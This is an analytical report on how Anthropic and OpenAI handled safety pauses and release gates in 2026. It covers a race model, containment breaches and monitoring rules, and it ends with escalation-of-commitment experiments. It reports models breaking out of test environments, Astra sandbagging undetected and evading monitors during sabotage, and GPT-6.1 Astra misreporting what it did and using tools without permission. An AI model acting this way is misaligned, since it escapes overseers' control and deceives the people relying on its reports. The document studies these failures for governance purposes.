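The exception also covers Critical systems. OpenAI had a written rule that if a model reached the Critical threshold, the company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But it said from the start that it expected to update the framework, and so probably this rule, before any of its models reached that threshold. It announced a revision in August 2026, the same month it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model that became Astra.

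OpenAI starts from a requirement that it may lower if a rival is careless, while Anthropic starts from its own judgement of risks and benefits and must meet a stricter standard if it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful. OpenAI's approach is easier to check, because a company that wants to use an exception has to show that it applies.

### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic argued for giving up the unilateral pause on the grounds that if one developer paused, the others would continue. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, while the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research and influence policy. The world would be less safe than if the careful developer had kept going. An executive told TIME, according to Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged in February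 that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

Rivals probably would not all stop because Anthropic did, but some have imitated its restraint before. In a post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies had introduced similar filters against biological weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this the "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he considers such effects very strong. Rivals could respond this way and still refuse to stop if companies copy easy precautions but not burdensome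 ones, since a long pause would be extremely burdensome. Still, nobody has tested how rivals or governments would react if a leading developer stopped and published its reasons.

The claim that careless developers would take over depends on the length of the pause and on who is in second place. A company with a three-month lead can pause for two months and still be ahead. Anthropic's better argument is that some pauses would have no foreseeable end. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that the highest standard of security for AI models, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Promising to wait for such safeguards could therefore mean leaving the field. That is a good reason not to promise an unlimited pause, but a company could still promise a limited one, for example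 until it had used up its lead.

The premise also assumes that the company considering a pause is more careful than the one that would replace it. Every developer can believe this about itself. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that the two companies cared more about beating each other and global competitors than about safety. One former employee's view doesn't show that the companies are equally careless. But if the next developer is about as careful as the one that pauses, the world loses much less when the lead changes.

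A less careful company taking the lead would not necessarily make the world less safe, because competition makes companies hurry. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead makes the Race to the Top work better but also accelerates the field. A pause would remove some of that acceleration. Whether this outweighs the loss of a careful leader depends on how the remaining companies would behave, and a formal model is useful for studying that.

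### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a game-theory paper first circulated in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

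A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − 0.2, which gives the runner-up an expected payoff of about s − 0.2. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it expects 0.5s. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile whenever s − 0.2 is greater than 0.5s, which means whenever s is greater than 0.4. The leader chooses 0.4, the safest level at which it still wins, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a lead of 0.5 would have allowed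 it to be perfectly safe.

The table gives the average chance of disaster when capabilities vary randomly between 0 and 1. In the third column, teams don't know even their own capability, and each chooses a safety level of 1/(ne), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Disaster if everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
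| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Additional teams raise the risk in these cases because the best two are likely to be closer together, and enmity raises it because losing hurts more. More surprisingly, knowing rivals' capabilities can also raise the risk, because a team that knows it is slightly behind knows exactly how much safety it must give up to win, and the leader has to respond. This complicates Anthropic's conditional commitments, which work only if developers know a good deal about each other. However, knowing a rival's safeguards is different from knowing its capabilities.

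The same arithmetic applies to a lone pause. Suppose the leader in the example drops out. If the runner-up has no other rival, it no longer needs to hurry, and the risk falls from 60 percent to zero. But if a third team is only 0.05 behind the runner-up, the highest safety level at which the runner-up can stay ahead is 0.05 divided by 0.5, or 0.1, and the risk rises to 90 percent. If the third team is 0.3 behind, the risk falls to 40 percent. So in this model a lone pause increases the danger only when the remaining competitors are closer to each other than the leader was to the runner-up. Anthropic's conclusion may be right for a crowded field, but it doesn't follow just from the fact that others would continue.

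The model leaves out a good deal. It assumes that all teams fear disaster equally, while Anthropic worries about developers who take the danger less seriously and might be reckless even without a close rival. It also assumes a single race with one winner, whereas real companies release one AI model after another and can learn from each other's accidents. And precautions don't always slow developers much. Anthropic wrote that it had implemented its ASL-3 safeguards with a reasonable burden on its operations, which suggests that competition is a weaker excuse for skipping those safeguards than for skipping the much harder ones that come later.

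### The threshold Anthropic met in November

On 10 November 2026, nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The old promise might have applied to this threshold. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the policy then in force allowed two ways to meet the threshold. One was a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The other was progress at twice the baseline rate, provided that AI had plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seemed likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

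A doubling counted whether Anthropic observed it or expected it. The company based its announcement on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this. The two statements are consistent because the earlier one was about a single model and the announcement was about the direction of the company's research.

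Counting expectations makes the rule stricter, which is sensible because the research behind an acceleration is already finished by the time it shows up in test scores. Anthropic had acknowledged on 2 November that it had previously recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards. METR, which had seen confidential data, thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July. But the filing did not specify which models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, so outsiders can't check its forecast.

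The policy did not require Anthropic to slow down. The company's plans at this threshold were:

- ambitious research into security
- records of all critical AI development, with AI systems searching them for threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or by other AI systems
- systematic tests of whether its models had developed dangerous goals
- internal attacks on its safeguards that found more weaknesses than its rewards programme for outside hackers
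- Risk Reports on all of this, open to external review

The recommendations for the industry were much more demanding. In the February version, a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that neither a leading state's operatives nor a malicious employee with full access could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Under the 2023 promise, a company that reached a threshold and could not provide the required safeguards had to pause. Anthropic had included dramatic acceleration of AI development among its thresholds in March 2025, so the old policy might well have forced a pause in November 2026. This depends on what safeguards the policy would have required and whether Anthropic had them.

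OpenAI's threshold for a halt was higher. Under its 2025 rules, self-improvement counts as Critical if a model can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if AI makes progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months.

### The critics and Anthropic's replies

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They also accused the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concluded that it was "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported that the nonprofit cited the February decision to drop the unilateral pause.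 More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

Anthropic announced the February rewrite and explained it at length, so "quietly" is an unfair description of it. The word fits the November announcement better, because Zinner found that announcement only in the filing and not in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The coalition's breadth is less informative than it seems, because its members include campaigners for a pause and the founder of a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They agree that Anthropic is hypocritical but not on what its rule should have been.

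Earlier in the year, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* had made a more specific objection. It conceded that a company might fall behind without doing much to reduce the overall risk, but described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development and faster development encourages companies to loosen their commitments further. This is a serious problem for Anthropic's argument, because each company treats its rivals' behaviour as a given even though its own behaviour influences theirs.

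Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the statement. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he was unsure whether it could be moral for a careful company to build dangerous AI before a careless one does. But he was confident that anyone who accepts that task has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

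Amodei answers that Anthropic has tried. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that on 12 September he had urged the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. In his November essay he proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors without people. He wrote that Anthropic had taken voluntary first steps towards following these principles and had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In October, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he had given the example of holding back the Mythos model for four months.

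He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise sets no threshold, test or date, so nobody outside the company could tell whether Anthropic had broken it. The securities filing gives some reason to doubt that the company would stop if its rivals did not. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted the filing to mean that self-improvement is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it.

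### Mistaken rules and inconvenient ones

A company should correct a safety rule that turns out to be wrong, but it might also abandon a good rule because following it is about to become burdensome. It will usually give similar reasons in both cases. Anthropic's move to a longer assessment cycle in October 2024 looks like a correction, because the old cycle led to rushed tests, which would have been a problem even if no launch had depended on them.

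The exemption for insiders in May 2025 is harder to classify. A change made on a random day of the year would have had about a 2 percent chance of falling in the eight days before the launch. But people often discover a rule's defects when they first try to apply it, so the timing isn't proof of bad faith. It would help to know when someone first objected to the rule. Anthropic had reviewed which attackers ASL-3 should cover in October 2024, and could have made its argument about the small number of capable employees then. Internal messages from that autumn making the same point would suggest a genuine correction. If the point first came up when staff reported that they couldn't finish the security work before the launch, the change would look like a concession to the schedule.

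The direction of the changes is also evidence, since honest corrections should sometimes make rules stricter. Anthropic's record is mixed. It added a weapons threshold in 2025 and a requirement for some external reviews in 2026, but it dropped its commitment to pause, and a pause would have been a far greater burden than either addition.

Anthropic largely explained the February rewrite itself. It wrote that it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels, where it might find the requirements impossible to meet alone. It also identified a real defect in the old thresholds. Its models passed most quick biology tests, but even a long laboratory trial left their danger unclear. That defect calls for better tests, and Anthropic had dealt with it by applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic still recommends demanding safeguards at the higher levels to the whole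 industry, so it did not decide they were unnecessary. It gave up the promise because the promise was about to constrain it, and whether that was justified depends on whether the argument about rivals is correct.

Developers could make such changes much easier to judge by publishing what the old rule would have required for the models they were building at the time. OpenAI did this on a small scale when it reported Astra's scores on the tests it was retiring. Anthropic could do the same by assessing its position in November 2026 against its 2025 policy, which would show whether dropping the pause had changed what it was allowed to do.

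## Releases and training runs that were stopped in 2026

Anthropic held a model back even though it had dropped its promise to pause two months earlier. OpenAI then stopped or slowed its work four times between July and September, twice because a model had got out of a restricted environment.

| Began | What the developer held back | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's public release of Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking ability | About two months |
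| July or August | Some of OpenAI's training of its newest models | A break-in by OpenAI's models during a test | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| 7 August | Parts of Astra's development, and its release | A capability threshold | 27 days until release |
| 20 September | OpenAI's training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model's access to the internet | 11 days |
| 28 September | OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Release cancelled |

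### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but did not offer it to the public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme to help them secure their own software. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic's caution therefore had a real basis. The lead may also have made caution easier, since a company that far ahead in a valuable skill can wait a while without losing its lead.

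On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The public had waited about two months, so Amodei must have been using different dates when he later mentioned four months.

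A company can agree to a restricted release more easily than to a refusal, much as OpenAI's fallback plan for GPT-4o would have made bad news easier to accept. A restricted release also reduces the harm of stopping a release unnecessarily, because some defenders get the model early. However, the organisations that Anthropic didn't select had to wait.

### The July break-in and the first pause

OpenAI's stops began with the July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal security test. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also broke into four other services. The model mainly responsible was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had no plans to release it, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Safety reviews that happen only before a release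 would therefore not have covered it.

OpenAI immediately paused research in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks) on the latest models it meant to release. The public learned of this second pause on 18 August, after it had ended. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold then and restarted on 28 August.

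Work could resume once it met new requirements. OpenAI required stronger isolation for code written by a model, and better evidence throughout training that the model was behaving as intended. It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. If the monitoring system found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it would alert the safety, security and research teams. If they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, OpenAI expected them to pause the work. This rule is better than most criteria set in advance because it covers what to do when people are unsure.

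OpenAI did not quantify the losses from the pause. The pause also disrupted safety research, which needs to run models too. The company limited this disruption by moving safety and alignment work into the new environments first.

### The threshold that slowed Astra

OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August for a different reason. After several days of evaluating the model and consulting experts, it concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's rules require safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so it paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

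OpenAI acted on a suspicion that turned out to be correct. It could have waited for proof if it had wanted to keep to a schedule. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders can't say how long the delay was.

The threshold was only part of the reason for slowing down. Earlier that week, OpenAI staff had told a security conference that the company was already slowing its testing while it improved security. OpenAI said the incident and the evidence about Astra were separate developments that together made the work more urgent, and both led to some of the same measures. Its announcements attribute the decisions to the company as a whole. Altman publicly defended them, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety work.

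The same month, Anthropic argued that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after someone mistakenly gave them an internet connection. Anthropic's incident was less serious because its models had not broken out of a closed environment, but it still shows that an embarrassing incident doesn't automatically make a developer stop.

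### How a model rated Critical reached the public

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored perfectly on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than Sol and also used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work led by experts, Astra broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and operating system.

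Two days later OpenAI released the model. It went first to a limited set of organisations and was due to reach paying customers within days, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The Critical rating therefore set the conditions of the release and some of its timing but, as OpenAI's rules allow, did not prevent it.

The conditions were stricter than for earlier models. OpenAI initially let only a small group of testers use Astra for the most advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to add vetted defenders later. Astra refused a broader range of requests from accounts that seemed risky. Whenever customers used it with tools, automated monitors checked its reasoning and actions and could stop it. The model also had to pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI staff could use it.

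OpenAI warned that these safeguards would also sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged the limits would keep some agencies and businesses from repairing their systems. OpenAI accepted that it would wrongly block some requests so that it could release the model.

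The argument for release was weakest on monitoring, which OpenAI was relying on more heavily just as it became less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to perform badly on purpose, it could do so undetected, and it could sometimes get past the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage.

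OpenAI answered that Astra was less likely to misbehave in the first place. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but part of the drop could be because Astra revealed less. The tests in which Astra passed up a chance to misbehave, such as the one with a planted target, are better evidence because they examined what the model did. OpenAI also pointed out that the evasion had mostly occurred when testers asked for it.

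Senator Chris Van Hollen had asked OpenAI to reconsider the release and was still waiting for answers on 29 September, according to a post quoted in *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (lamplighter, 2026). OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, a second model that it rates Critical. The UK AI Security Institute tested both models with their safeguards off and reported in December that the results supported the rating.

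### Two separate stops in September

On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work continued for another two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. Unless the alarm fell outside the 30-minute rule from August, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours. Under that rule, staff were responsible for stopping the work if in doubt.

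OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and blocked internet access at two independent layers. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the exercise had uncovered a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's source code had contained a fix for the error since February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but updated versions came out only after OpenAI disclosed the flaw.

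OpenAI decided for itself when its defences were good enough. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the patches, Reuters reported.

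The second stop became public on 28 September, while the training pause was still in force. OpenAI had been preparing to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but researchers raised concerns during internal testing. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was worse than its predecessor in two respects: it did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

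OpenAI's own pages suggest that the training pause and the cancelled launch were separate decisions, although they overlapped and both involved models exceeding their limits. Beaumont (2026) reported both in one article, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI's October account of the pause, is about containing models during training and evaluation, and distinguishes those settings from the ones in which customers use released models. The launch decision was about how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved towards users. OpenAI described the model that reached the internet only as a research model, so there is no good reason to assume that it was GPT-6.1 Astra.

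Beaumont called the launch delayed, but Zeff's description of it as scrapped has proved more accurate. By November, OpenAI's *Safety* page listed GPT-6.1 Sol among the company's latest models and linked to a safety report on GPT-6.1 Terra, but did not mention GPT-6.1 Astra.

This is the best evidence from OpenAI that a review can stop a release even when the launch is close. The company was days or weeks from release, and Altman was due to address its annual developer conference the next day. After the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI had promised to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, and it kept that promise here. But it had released the original Astra only 25 days earlier, so customers already had a very strong model. That made cancelling this one much easier than if the company had had nothing new to sell.

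Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Comparing a model with its predecessor is a clear test and hard to dispute, but a developer that asks only whether each model is at least as safe as the last could keep releasing models that are too dangerous, particularly as their abilities grow.

### Reviews before release

On the day the cancellation became public, OpenAI also published guidelines for reviewing models much earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that AI safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous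 as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour can emerge at each level of capability.

In September, training continued until something went wrong, and staff then had to justify stopping it. Under the proposal, the people who want to continue would have to write a safety case explaining why that is safe. How much this helps depends on who judges the safety case and whether they can reject it, since a team with a training run waiting can write a long document that leaves out unfavorable details.

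In November OpenAI divided a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, the company may halt training or decide against a release, according to 日本時事新聞.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's alignment to prevent harm. Frontier training runs have no internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system alerts security staff and automatically halts the work. A central control system can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The automatic halt is the more important response to what happened in September, because it does not depend on people deciding to give an order.

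In internal deployment, employees use the model for ordinary work, and it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI considers this a major change in risk. Before internal deployment, the model must pass tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, while others replay records of earlier coding work to show how the model tends to behave. OpenAI then monitors all use by staff, watching especially for attempts to send confidential information elsewhere.

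Before a public release, the company runs more safety tests and automated attacks and publishes a system card. Outside testers examine the most capable models. Reviewers also re-examine the warnings that monitoring produced while staff used the model. Having this evidence before a launch is near could relieve some schedule pressure. Internal use could also create a different kind of pressure, because by then hundreds of employees may depend on the model and want to keep it.

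OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The word "may" allows a model to move from one stage to the next without the group looking at it.

### Whether the gates worked

One reading of these events is that the developers' reviews worked, since they found dangerous abilities or bad behaviour and the companies held the models back. A less flattering reading is that the companies stopped because their models had caused trouble in public, and that the reviews had little to do with it.

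For training, the evidence favours the second reading. Both of OpenAI's general pauses followed containment failures. OpenAI required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and it had rated Sol, which was about the same scale as the model mainly responsible for the July incident, one level lower. It later concluded that the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented that incident. It had not applied them to its own research, where no review required them.

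The release decisions fit the first reading better. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April, before OpenAI's July incident. OpenAI slowed Astra because of a threshold it had written down years earlier, and testers found GPT-6.1 Astra's faults before customers used it. In each case, the developer acted on evidence it had gathered about the model before launch.

The July incident probably made the later reviews stricter. OpenAI based one of Astra's tests on it, and GPT-6.1 Astra failed partly for overstepping its authority, behaviour that had been in the news all summer. Releasing such a model in October would have been commercially risky as well as unsafe. The day after the cancellation became public, AI executives were due at the White House, where they faced pressure over the misuse of their models. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have cancelled the same launch in a quiet year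 with a rival about to overtake it.

The risk of losing staff may have mattered as much as publicity. Several senior safety staff had left OpenAI by August, including Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the company was making a legitimate effort and that more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, employees had some power over these decisions that the written procedure doesn't mention. It depends on how easily they can find work elsewhere and whether they know what is happening.

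None of the stops tested how long a company would keep a release or training run on hold under competitive pressure. OpenAI's pause in training and evaluation lasted only 11 days, though the company later said the pause had hurt its competitive position, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Freedman expected the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment.

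Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, cared more about whether a pause achieved its purpose than how long it lasted. By August the industry had adopted the word "pacing", and people from all the frontier AI companies had joined a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Toner argued that pacing meant companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than a fixed delay. She considered OpenAI's August pause a positive sign and a possible guide for handling later safety concerns.

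The August pause was probably too short by Toner's standard. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and 23 days later a research model reached the internet. The company had described new controls meant to prevent this even if one system were compromised. It may not have finished installing them everywhere, and its monitoring did catch the problem quickly. But OpenAI had judged its environments safe enough to resume large-scale training, and it had to stop again within a month.

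The test for resuming work can also be too narrow. OpenAI described an internal model that kept looking for ways around its restrictions where earlier models would have given up. The company tested its new safeguards by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the safeguards caught far more of the bad actions, according to IT Brief New Zealand. This is a sensible first check, but it mainly shows that the company has dealt with the failures it already knew about.

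Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, welcomed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. But he told the Science Media Centre, in *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault does not necessarily remove the cause. He wanted evidence that any improvement extended beyond those tests. He also wanted independent oversight and a way to establish how companies reach such decisions, which he said should not depend solely on a voluntary process.

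Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the halt welcome but "one small step", and asked for enforceable rules led by governments. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone was debating the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the information OpenAI had released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how dangerous a model would have to be for OpenAI to make the same decision again.

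## Experiments on why people continue failing projects and what makes them stop

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results, but one case can't show what made its executives willing to stop. Researchers can get closer to an answer with experiments in which they give several groups of people the same bad news about the same project, vary one condition, such as who started the project, and count how many people in each group continue. Psychologists and management scholars have run such experiments since the 1970s, usually with invented companies and imaginary money. They still disagree about how strong the urge to continue is, but they have tested remedies, and a company could build several of them into a release gate.

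### Staw's two-step investment task

In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) asked business students to play an executive at a company with falling earnings. They read ten years of sales and profit figures, then gave $10 million of research money to one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. A randomly chosen half then read that, over the next five years, their division had recovered while the other sank further into loss. The rest read the reverse. The students then divided another $20 million between the divisions. To measure the effect of personal responsibility, Staw told other students that someone else had made the first investment.

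Students who had chosen a division themselves and then received bad news gave it 64.8 percent of the new money, or about $13.0 million. Those whose choice had done well gave it 46.0 percent, or $9.2 million. The difference was smaller among students who had not made the first choice. The usual explanation is self-justification. People like to think they are competent, and investing more might still prove them right. *Vicarious entrapment*, a later paper, cites several experiments in which people escalated less when they were not personally responsible.

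But Staw's task had no correct answer. The students didn't know what another million dollars would earn in either division, so they could reasonably have favoured either one. They might have thought that the struggling division needed the money more, or that research takes longer than five years to pay off. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, pointed out that experiments of this kind had shown that people decide differently after bad news, but not that they decide wrongly.

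### A weak replication record

Armstrong and his colleagues expected to find the same effect in marketing. They obtained Staw's original materials and changed the research money to advertising, and later to product design. All 365 participants made the first choice themselves, because Staw had found the strongest effect among people who did. Some saw five years of results and others saw five quarters, in case people thought it was too early to judge. The table compares their results with Staw's.

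| Decision and participants | Share reinvested after poor results | Share reinvested after good results |
|---|---|---|
| Staw: research, undergraduates | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Advertising, five years, MBA students | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Advertising, five years, undergraduates | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| Advertising, five quarters, undergraduates | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| Advertising, five years, New Zealand undergraduates | 49.8% | 50.4% |
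| Advertising, five quarters, New Zealand undergraduates | 58.1% | 54.2% |
| Product design, five years, New Zealand undergraduates | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Product design, five quarters, New Zealand undergraduates | 47.5% | 56.3% |

In five of the seven new comparisons, people reinvested less after poor results than after good ones, and the two exceptions were not statistically significant. Across all seven, the averages were 54.1 percent after poor results and 55.2 percent after good ones. Some of the groups had fewer than 20 people, so any one comparison could easily have missed a modest effect. Together, though, the seven results are hard to reconcile with a gap as large as Staw's 19 percentage points.

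Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated Staw's experiment using his scenario translated into Polish. They recruited 425 people and excluded those who finished implausibly fast or slowly, which left 365. Participants gave more money to divisions that were doing well. Whether they had made the first investment themselves made almost no difference to how much they gave (p = 0.83) or to how they reacted to bad news (p = 0.70). Both p-values are far above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so the results don't support Staw's finding. The sample was about 50 percent larger than his and had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.26 standard deviations.

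The Polish experiment did leave out Staw's step of asking the responsible students to explain their first choice in writing, which may have strengthened their attachment to it. This omission is unlikely to fully explain the different results, because Armstrong's participants also wrote down their reasons and still showed little escalation. Other attempts have had mixed results. Białek and his colleagues cite an experiment that found escalation among German participants but not Chinese ones. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose methods the researchers had registered in advance, found partial support for Staw.

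The wider literature is more favourable. A 2012 meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier results) by Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles covered more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more time and money. Other researchers cite it as evidence that responsibility matters too. But a meta-analysis can exaggerate an effect if journals have mostly published the experiments that found one, so it doesn't cancel out two large failures to replicate.

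In many experiments cited in *The goal is attainable* (Liang, 2021), people also became keener to continue a project as it neared completion, apparently whether or not they were responsible for it. Continuing is often the right decision. If a company has spent $95 million of a $100 million budget and the finished product will bring in $20 million, it should spend the last $5 million, even though it should never have started. For an AI developer, the same calculation, which leaves out how dangerous the model is, favours release very strongly, because the company has paid for nearly all of the model's development by the time of a release review.

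These studies test two claims. Staw claimed that people invest more after failure than after success, especially if the failure is their own, but the evidence for this is now weak. The evidence is stronger for a more modest claim, that people often continue a project when the figures they have favour stopping. This second claim is also closer to what happens at a release gate.

### Testing remedies on executives

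Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested the more modest claim on senior executives who had to decide whether to drop a new product. Unlike Staw's students, the executives had figures that pointed to a right answer. In a later version of this kind of case, a company considers spending $2.5 million on machinery to make an improved valve for trucks. Two years after the launch, its market share is far below the forecast because of a production fault that nobody can correct. If the company stops, it can sell the machinery for a guaranteed sum substantially larger than what it can expect to earn by continuing.

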